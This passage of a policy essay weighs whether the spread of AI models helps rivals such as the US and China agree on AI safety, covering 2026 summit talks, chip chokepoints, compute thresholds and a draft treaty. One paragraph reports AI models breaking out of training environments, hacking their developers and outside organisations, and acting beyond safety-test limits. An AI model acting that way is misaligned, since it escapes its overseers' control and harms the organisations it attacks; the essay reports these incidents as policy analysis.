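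These agreements support the claim that rivals can unite against newcomers, but they mainly restrained other countries. The American and Soviet arsenals kept growing, reaching a combined total of more than 60,000 warheads in the mid-1980s. China, whose test had caused so much alarm, did not join the treaty until 1992. The precedent is therefore better evidence that the leaders could agree to withhold dangerous models than that they could agree to limit how fast they develop their own.

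It is also weaker for software, because one release of a model's weights can supply everyone who wants them. A country that knew how to build a bomb still needed plutonium or enriched uranium, which takes large plants to produce. Each new nuclear power had to produce its own, so China's test came as a warning while there was still time to stop most other countries. Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today.

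Neither superpower sold nuclear weapons, but China may benefit from the spread of AI models, since four of the five near-frontier developers that publish large models are Chinese. Suppose that publishing these models is worth 10 to China in sales and influence, and that their misuse does 7.5 in harm to China and 7.5 to the United States. China still comes out 2.5 ahead, so it has reason to keep publishing despite the shared danger. But the United States would gain 7.5 if China stopped, so it could offer China something worth 5 in return, which would leave each country 2.5 better off. China would stop without such an offer only if misuse did it more than 10 in harm.

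### A smaller prize

The value of a lead depends on how long it lasts. Suppose the first company to release a new ability earns 1 unit a month until a rival matches it, and skipping a safety check raises a company's chance of being first by 20 percentage points. If rivals take twelve months to catch up, the lead is worth 12 and skipping the check is worth 2.4. If they take three months, the lead is worth 3 and skipping is worth 0.6. A company that expects skipping the check to cost it 1 in accidents would skip it in the first case but not in the second, and the break-even point is a lead of five months. Gan finds that labs would slow down if they published all their research immediately, which is the extreme case where no lab has a lead.

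AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* applies similar reasoning to countries. It argues that the United States can't indefinitely keep China from getting more computing power, and that ten times the compute brings much less than ten times the performance. Several powers are therefore likely to end up with advanced AI, so the United States may as well cooperate with China against catastrophic risks while competing in other areas.

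The premise that no lead will last is doubtful, though. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was probably "many years behind" in chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A government that believes this may expect its advantage in compute to last longer than the few months by which Chinese models trail. Diminishing returns on tests also don't have to mean diminishing returns in power, since a model only slightly better than its rivals may be the first to break a cipher.

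The belief that one lead will be permanent is an even bigger obstacle. Chatham House describes the goal of the competition as a superintelligence that would give the winning country an advantage its rivals could not match. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* reports that President Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" before the September summit with Xi Jinping. Someone who expects a final, decisive lead has little reason to be reassured that earlier leads lasted only months.

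The price of a new AI capability falls fastest soon after it first appears, so the commercial reward for being first is often brief. That could reduce the incentive to race, yet OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing their spending several-fold a year with followers close behind them. They may expect a larger reward later, or each may need a series of brief leads to keep its customers. Smaller rewards for each advance don't slow the race if companies always have another advance to pursue.

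### Who gains more

A government may refuse a deal that benefits it because the deal benefits a rival more. Political scientists call this a concern for *relative gains*. In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991), Duncan Snidal argued that this concern obstructs cooperation much less when there are more than two rivals.

Suppose a deal is worth 3 to the United States and 4 to China, and that the United States cares only about how its gain compares with the average gain of its rivals. If there are n states and the others gain nothing, the deal improves the American position by

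3 − 4/(n − 1).

The result is −1 with two states, so the United States refuses, but 1 with three, so it accepts. It still falls behind China, but it moves further ahead of the third state. Refusing also becomes riskier, because other states can make deals with one another and leave the refusing state behind.

Joseph Grieco, whose earlier work Snidal had criticised, replied in 1993 that such models do not capture how states think about relative gains. He argued that a state cares much more about the gains of a long-standing adversary than about those of an ally. If China accounts for 80% of American concern about rivals, the deal changes the American position by 3 − 0.8 × 4, or −0.2, however many other states there are, so the United States would refuse it.

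Snidal's result also changes if outsiders share the benefit. Suppose the United States and China each spend 10 on a precaution that gives every state 15. They each gain a net 5, while every outsider gains 15 without spending anything. The table shows how each arrangement would affect the American position.

| States | Private deal, all rivals matter equally | Private deal, China is 80% of the concern | Precaution that benefits everyone |
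|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | not applicable | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.2 | −5 |
| 5 | 2 | −0.2 | −7.5 |
| 10 | 2.6 | −0.2 | −8.9 |

More rivals therefore make it easier to exchange something useful in private, such as the results of safety tests, but harder for two states to take on the burden of a pause that protects everybody. These are extreme cases, since real governments also care about what they gain themselves, which makes each deal more attractive than it appears in the table.

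Snidal accepted that relative gains can matter a great deal when two large states dominate, and AI is close to that situation. In September 2026, the developers within a year of the frontier came from only two countries, as they had two years earlier. But China, a rival of the United States, had replaced France, a US ally.

Even people who want to slow down worry about who is ahead. In a September 2026 essay calling for a slowdown, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that a Chinese lead would pose a "grave danger" to the world (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026). Snidal's argument applies better to companies than to states, because each company has several serious competitors. It would apply better to states if the next few frontier developers appeared in, say, India, Japan and Brazil.

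### More countries with something to lose

Countries without a frontier developer face many of AI's dangers but receive little of the profit. They lose less from strict rules on frontier developers, so they have reason to demand such rules. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* reports that Brazil and South Korea have passed AI laws, the European Union and India have issued guidance, and the United Arab Emirates, like China, has published a framework for frontier risks.

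Such countries can also start negotiations that the great powers would not. GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* describes how the Netherlands and South Korea led worldwide consultations on military AI, which produced declarations in favour of human control over critical military technologies. The United Nations has set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on governing it. But the same article calls these efforts mostly disjointed and reactive.

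A middle power has no frontier development of its own to restrain, so it needs other leverage to bargain for restraint by others. The European Union can make access to its market conditional on following safety rules. The Netherlands makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, and South Korea makes much of the memory that AI chips need, but most countries have no comparable leverage.

Diffusion also gives middle powers benefits to protect. A government whose hospitals and businesses run on free Chinese models will be wary of rules that might cut off access to the next version. It may still want rules on the most dangerous models, especially after an accident at home. Whether diffusion makes these countries demand more regulation therefore depends on whether they experience its harms or its benefits first.

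### What the United States and China have agreed

The talks between Washington and Beijing are the best current test of these arguments, particularly the first. The two governments agreed to new talks on AI safety after Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. On 20 September, Bessent met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed a system of alerts about AI incidents that could threaten national security (ABC News, *Bessent*, 2026). After a summit in Washington later that week, both governments announced they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold an AI dialogue in November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

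Many details were still open. On 3 October, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) still described the alert system as something the United States would propose. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, said the two sides would need to use the November talks to define a major risk and a serious loss of control. They would also need to decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what would happen to a government that failed to report one.

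Bessent's plans overlapped with this list. He expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent announced that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. He described the agreement's scope inconsistently, first as "any military decisions" and then as any "major military operation". China's state news agency reported only that Xi had called for more coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control. Its article, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, ed., 2026), mentions neither a military agreement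 nor the incident channel. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

The incident channel had made little visible progress. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the dialogue as due that month. Neither government appears to have announced a result from a separate round by early December.

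### Did the spread of AI bring them to the table?

Some evidence supports the idea of a common enemy. In May, Bessent said that the two countries would establish a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. In September, he told Curi and Caputo that the talks would cover both open and closed models and ways of avoiding "shared risks" (*Scoop*, 2026). But the September and November announcements did not include the protocol or any restriction on releasing model weights.

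The governments' announcements have more to do with accidents and misunderstandings. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of their training environment and hacked OpenAI and the model-hosting site Hugging Face. Anthropic found that its models had compromised three other organisations. Google's Gemini and Moonshot's Kimi K3 also acted outside the limits of safety tests. The German Marshall Fund describes these incidents as background to the September summit. They would have alarmed both governments even if nobody had published any model weights.

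Another motive for talks is to learn about the other side. In July, Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, argued that talks let the United States see where China is going with AI and understand its vulnerabilities (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Chow also links the greater concern in Washington and Beijing to Anthropic's Mythos, a closed American model with unprecedented hacking abilities. This suggests that both governments were alarmed more by how capable the leading models had become than by how widely such abilities had spread.

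Trade also gave the governments a reason to meet. Their September exchanges on AI took place during economic and trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). AI might have received less attention if the same officials had not already been negotiating over tariffs and rare earths.

The timing also counts against diffusion as the main cause. The two governments held their first official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year President Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. No Chinese developer was within a year of the frontier in September 2024. The spread of AI to China since then probably helps explain why Washington thinks China is worth warning and hearing from. But diffusion to a rival also makes Washington more determined to stay ahead. In June 2026, Bessent called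 China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI, according to the headline of Seth (2026), *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*.

The channel could become more useful as attacks by unknown groups become more common. Suppose hackers use a Chinese open model to shut down an American power company. American officials might suspect the Chinese government, and the channel would let Chinese officials deny involvement and help find the attackers. But the more people who could have carried out an attack, the easier it is for a government that ordered it to blame someone else. A denial would be more credible with evidence, which is why the agreed contents of an alert are so important.

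Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the channel would require only an acceptance of "shared vulnerabilities", not mutual trust. But having a channel does not ensure that anyone will answer. In 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, pointed out that the arrangement leaves out the companies, which would usually be the first to know about an accident.

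### Late warnings, exclusive clubs and copying

Governments may be convinced of a common threat only when it is too late to contain it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature less than four years after China's nuclear test, but open models trail the leaders in cyber skills by only about six or seven months. Roughly six months passed between the Beijing summit and the Shenzhen meeting, and by then no one had publicly described a working incident channel. At that pace, governments would still be discussing a dangerous ability when the first open model acquired it. To avoid that, they would need to agree in advance on which test results should lead developers to withhold a model, and act on the leaders' results before followers catch up.

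An agreement among suppliers can also look like an attempt to protect their own position. India condemned the Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory because it allowed five countries to keep nuclear weapons and asked all others to do without. China already objects to measures that would restrict its ability to catch up in AI. In September, its foreign ministry rejected American companies' calls to slow down and warned against "fear-mongering". China would find it easier to accept a rule that applied equally to the strongest American models and left weaker models free to spread.

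The United States has not offered much in return. It kept chip export controls out of the September talks, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met, the Commerce Department tightened the controls, including those on chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Chips are the most obvious thing the United States could trade for restraint over open models, but they would also help Chinese developers close the gap. Bessent has argued that keeping the American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. On that view, the shared danger comes from China, which gives the United States a reason to race.

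The dispute over distillation makes trust harder to build, but it has not stopped the talks. Bessent and He met twelve days after the American agencies' accusations, which China called groundless. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group expects later meetings to cover more sensitive subjects, including distillation. Governments can keep an incident channel open while they argue about distillation, but they would find it much harder to exchange details of how their best models work.

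### When each side is right

The spread of an AI capability is most likely to bring rivals together when it threatens both of them, neither earns much from supplying it, and few enough organisations have it that they can still withhold it. The ability to help someone make a contagious biological weapon comes closest to meeting these conditions. An epidemic would cross borders, and a company that refused to provide such help would lose few customers. Hacking tools fit less well, because governments also use them and open models already provide some of them.

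The hope that spreading capabilities will make winning less valuable is justified if followers catch up quickly and nobody expects the next advance to settle the competition. Those conditions may hold in the market for everyday AI services, but they do not hold in a race to build AI that can rapidly improve itself, where even a three-month lead might be enough for the winner to stay ahead.

Rivals worry less about relative gains when there are more of them, provided they are spread across several comparable powers and the members of a deal keep most of its benefits. If nearly all of them are in two hostile countries, a new company in either country strengthens that side and gives the other another reason to fear falling behind. Middle powers can help with agreements that the two countries already want by hosting negotiations or making market access depend on compliance. They have much less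 influence over a limit on the speed of AI development, because each of the two main rivals would still have to trust the other to stop.

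## Can an agreement be built around fewer parties than there are developers?

All ten developers within a year of the frontier depend on advanced chips, which very few companies can make. Governments that control the chips could therefore bind developers that never signed an agreement. They could also aim only to delay the spread of a dangerous ability, or start with two or three members and add others later. Each approach would lower Hardin's *k*, the number of members who must act together before acting is worthwhile.

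| Approach | Parties it needs | What escapes it | How long it could last | Who gains power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling the chip supply | The United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands | Chips already sold, smuggled chips, Chinese production | Until about 2030 for the most advanced chips | The supplier states |
| Limiting training compute | The United States and China, then every state with large data centres | More efficient training, small clusters, existing models | A few years, or longer if algorithmic research stops too | The governments that run the inspections |
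| Giving defenders a head start | The leaders, plus followers if the head start is to be longer | Dangers with no quick defence | Months | Companies that choose who gets early access |
| Starting with a small group | A few founders | States that stay outside | As long as membership pays | The founders |

### Who controls the chips

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the leading AI chips. Their fast memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Epoch AI lists these as the main chokepoints. It also found that just four buyers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, bought more than 90% of the fast memory and advanced packaging capacity in 2025, measured by value. At the end of that year, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute,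 according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

The number of suppliers that have to cooperate depends on the product. ASML alone could stop a country from building a factory for the most advanced chips, because no other company sells the machines needed to make them. Cutting a country off from fast memory would require all three of its makers to cooperate, since any one of them could break the embargo. An agreement is therefore easiest to build around the product with the fewest suppliers.

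China is developing its own supply, but it is far behind. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce the equivalent of 880,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2026, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. China probably won't have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. It is catching up faster in memory. Manufacturers make fast memory by stacking DRAM, and the Chinese company CXMT raised its share of the DRAM market from 4% to 10% in the year to mid-2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable fast memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028.

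Smuggling also weakens control over chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. The 90% interval is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. In the largest known case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

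How much these leaks matter depends on what the agreement is for. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner distinguishes *frontier targets*, which concern the most capable models at any time, from *fixed-capability targets*, which concern a particular ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. Toner thinks export controls can realistically reduce the number of developers able to build the largest clusters but are useless against someone with eight chips in a basement.

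Control over chips can support a limit on the speed of frontier development for longer than it can keep a known ability from spreading. For example, Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's, which makes it hard for Chinese developers to overtake the leaders. But 10,000 H100s running efficiently could perform 10²⁶ operations in about four months, and the chips smuggled into China would fill 66 clusters of that size.

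Such control would also give a few governments power over everyone else's use of AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* points out that shortages of chip components already affect who gets compute and at what price. A group of supplier states could create such shortages deliberately. The United States already leads a coalition called Pax Silica, which Chatham House describes as based on shared interests in supply chains and economic advantage. As the target of a suppliers' agreement, China would have good reason to speed up its own production, which would shorten the agreement's useful life.

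### Why compute thresholds decay

A compute threshold reduces the number of parties by exempting developers whose models fall below it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes thresholds as an initial filter for models that may pose a high risk, and notes that treaty proposals generally set them lower than existing laws do. A high threshold can miss important models, as California's 10²⁶ FLOP threshold misses most of the 2026 Claude models, but a low one covers developers far from the frontier.

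Even a well-chosen threshold becomes less useful as algorithms improve. If a capability takes C₀ operations today, and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after t years it takes

C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ.

The table shows what happens to a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
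| 2× | 5 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 3× | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.1 × 10²³ |
| 10× | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | 10²³ | 10²¹ |

At the threefold rate, the capability would take about 10²⁵ FLOP after two years and 4 × 10²⁴ after three. After five years, it would take less compute than an open network of volunteers used to train Covenant-72B. At the tenfold rate, it would fall below that level in about 28 months.

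Governments can respond by lowering the threshold each year, but they would then have to supervise more and more developers. If they raise it to follow the frontier, the list of developers stays short but older capabilities spread freely. Raising it makes sense if the goal is to limit the speed of AI development, but withholding a dangerous ability requires lowering it. Pilz and colleagues therefore conclude that overseeing the largest compute users can address the most severe risks, at least for a time.

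### Treaties that limit training and research

An early draft treaty provides for regular revision of its compute threshold. Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, based partly on principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Member states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold.

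*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, goes much further. It would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors and could use only methods on an approved list. The draft would also ban further training of an existing model if that training used more than 10²³ FLOP.

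Under these rules, Moonshot could not have trained Kimi K2.5, which took nearly six times the limit. The draft sets the limit this low partly to allow for better algorithms, and partly because nobody can reliably predict what a new model can do before training it.

To enforce the limits, states would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into declared facilities, where inspectors could monitor its use. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would have to run continuously for two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite hard to find. For smaller clusters, governments would rely more on sales records, interviews and whistleblowers.

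Monitoring only new chips would be simpler. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If the total stock of computing power grew at that rate, chips sold before the agreement would make up only 16% of it after two years. Scher and colleagues object that the danger depends on how many unmonitored chips exist, not on their share of the total. This objection is strong if the aim is to prevent even one forbidden training run, since a secret project could use old chips however many new ones inspectors monitored.

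The draft also restricts research into more efficient training methods, better AI chips and decentralised training that could evade the limits. Without these restrictions, if training efficiency tripled each year, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take under 4 × 10²² after three years. A legal cluster of 16 H100s could then train it in 27 days. After a little over four years, training the same model would take less compute than the level at which monitoring begins.

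Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, nearly two years' progress at the threefold rate. The United States and China would interview researchers and place auditors in some organisations to check that nobody is doing forbidden research. The draft estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Two large states could manage that number, but an algorithm is much easier to hide than a data centre.

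**The draft leaves existing models in use.** By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and some of them are available to download. The limit on further training would stop large changes to these models but not small ones. When DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model to reason using a larger model's outputs, each pass through the data took roughly 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, too little to require even monitoring. Removing a model's safeguards can take less compute than that. Scher and colleagues accept that once a model can cause a catastrophe, an agreement must also control how people use it, which requires much more intrusive inspection.

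The draft would catch some decentralised projects, because each Covenant-72B participant needed chips with more memory than the draft allows in an undeclared cluster. Participants with one older chip each, as in the Orion-100B run, would be harder to find.

**Two governments would have the final say.** The draft's executive council starts with only the United States and China, and either can veto a decision. A technical director can change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. A small council should make it easier to keep up with technical progress, because fewer members can block a change.

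Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers. They answer that the present course is more dangerous, because a private company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. That argument is convincing if superintelligence is near, but if it is decades away, people would live under surveillance for a long time before it prevented anything.

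The agreement would last until AI became safe enough to develop, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues admit the political will for it does not yet exist. They suggest starting with measures to build confidence and make AI projects more transparent, then adding restrictions in stages.

### Keeping dangerous models from terrorists

The superintelligence strategy that Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in 2025 has a narrower non-proliferation plan. According to Toner, its three parts are tracking advanced chips, protecting the weights of dangerous models from theft, and building safeguards that stop models from helping attackers. The plan aims to keep catastrophic abilities from terrorists and other malicious actors. For the race between great powers, the strategy relies instead on the threat that each would sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate.

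This plan requires fewer governments to trust one another than a joint limit on development does. The states that control the chips could track them, and the leading developers could protect their own weights. But the plan would fail if another developer published an equally dangerous model, so it would eventually need the consent of Chinese developers or their government.

Toner's main objection is that AI capable of doing harm gets cheaper every year. Nuclear non-proliferation would have become impossible if the amount of uranium needed for a bomb had kept shrinking until the soil of any large plot of land contained enough. A permanent ban on dangerous AI would likewise have to become more intrusive each year while working less well.

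The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* adds that even nuclear non-proliferation, which had uranium as a physical bottleneck, took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. These are good reasons to expect a permanent ban to fail, but they do not rule out a useful delay. Toner favours limited measures of that kind and suspects that many advocates of non-proliferation actually mean a delay of a year or two.

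### Using the time before a capability spreads

Toner calls the time between a clear warning of a dangerous ability and its wide availability an *adaptation buffer*. Society can use this time to prepare, and governments can lengthen it by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier or by delaying the release of models that have them.

One way to use the buffer is *staged access*. A developer first gives a model to people who can use it for defence, then sells guarded access to the public, and only later, if ever, publishes the weights. Mythos Preview gives an idea of how much time this might provide. Defenders with access from its announcement would have had about two months before the public got a model of similar ability, and seven months before anyone could download one with a comparable general score.

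One leading developer can begin staged access alone, but the buffer it creates ends when anyone else releases the same ability without restrictions. Lengthening that buffer would therefore require cooperation from the other leaders and from the five near-frontier developers that publish the weights of large models.

A longer delay also involves more parties. Suppose the first open model is due after seven months, but the defensive work takes two years. The open developers would have to wait another 17 months. If efficiency tripled each year, the compute needed would fall to about a fifth over that time. More developers could then reach the same ability, and each of them would also have to wait.

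The defensive work depends on the danger:

- **Hacking.** Toner suggests helping the operators of power grids and other essential services to strengthen their systems, building the best models' abilities into defensive software, and planning how to recover from large attacks.
- **Biological weapons.** Governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, watch for outbreaks and fund vaccines that work against many strains.

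Much of this work can be done without others' agreement, and a holdout can't undo it. A city, for example, can protect its water system even if other cities do nothing. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) recommends adaptation partly because controlling the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. The paper also notes that such control hinders beneficial uses.

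A buffer of a few months is more useful against hacking than against disease, since vaccines take much longer to develop than software fixes. The buffer may also end without warning, because, as Toner notes, a new technique could make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking. Toner does not offer buffers as an answer to AI that escapes human control, which could endanger everyone before its developer released it.

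Staged access lets leading companies, and the governments that advise them, decide who counts as a defender. If an American company gave early access only to American banks and software firms, a hospital in Brazil might face the same attacks with no time to prepare. Small software projects could also lose out, although large companies often depend on their code. A wider list would be fairer and protect more people, but each additional recipient could leak or misuse the model.

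### Starting with a few states

A small founding group can agree on terms before others join. The United States and China are the obvious founders of a limit on development, since all ten developers within a year of the frontier are based in those two countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years.

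Other states may prefer to benefit from the founders' restraint without joining. In Barrett's example of ten countries that can each reduce pollution, a fourth country gains 600 by staying outside a treaty that already has three members. It would join if members received another benefit worth more than 600. By the same formulas, the tenth country would need a benefit worth more than 12,600, because it could benefit from nine others' efforts without joining. Founders therefore need a reward that can still attract members after most countries have joined.

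Access to AI chips might be such a reward. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, members could normally buy chips from one another, while sales to outsiders would be refused by default. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips in member countries, which weakens the incentive to join, though members could withdraw that access too. The draft also mentions sanctions and, as a last resort, other action to disrupt dangerous projects. Taiwan could accept inspections without formally becoming a member, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

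This design is less one-sided than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because the limits on training would apply to the founders too. But the founders would control the council, and countries that joined under threat of losing access to chips would hardly be joining voluntarily. Chatham House observes that many developing countries care more about getting AI infrastructure than about regulating it, and that worries about access have reduced middle powers' interest in strict rules. A treaty that guaranteed these countries chips and existing models would ease the worry about access, but would still leave them with little say over the rules.

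*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that middle powers form their own group and pool their chips, researchers and data to build frontier models. It cites the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. It argues that a country without its own frontier model must either use less AI and fall behind, or depend on American or Chinese systems, whose owners could cut off service or demand worse terms.

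Members would need a great deal of money. The blueprint projects that the most expensive training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $500 million in 2025, and that the cluster for it will cost over $20 billion. Its plan relies on five European data centres with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. In November 2026, the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, spoke of seven. Seven such sites, with chips about 2.5 times as powerful as an H100, would have roughly as much compute as OpenAI alone had at the end of 2025.

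The blueprint's assessment of talent is more optimistic because 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But some of them have moved to American companies and might not want to leave.

A middle-power partnership could replace several national projects with one, leaving fewer parties to a later agreement. But if it succeeded, it would also add a frontier developer, and the two leading countries would have to include it in any limit on speed. If the United States and China agreed on the 10²⁴ limit first, the partnership could not legally train a competitive model. Middle powers therefore have reason to try to join as founders before the rules are fixed. The Netherlands and South Korea could ask for seats on the council in return for controlling exports of lithography machines and memory, but under the draft's rules each new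 seat would carry a veto.
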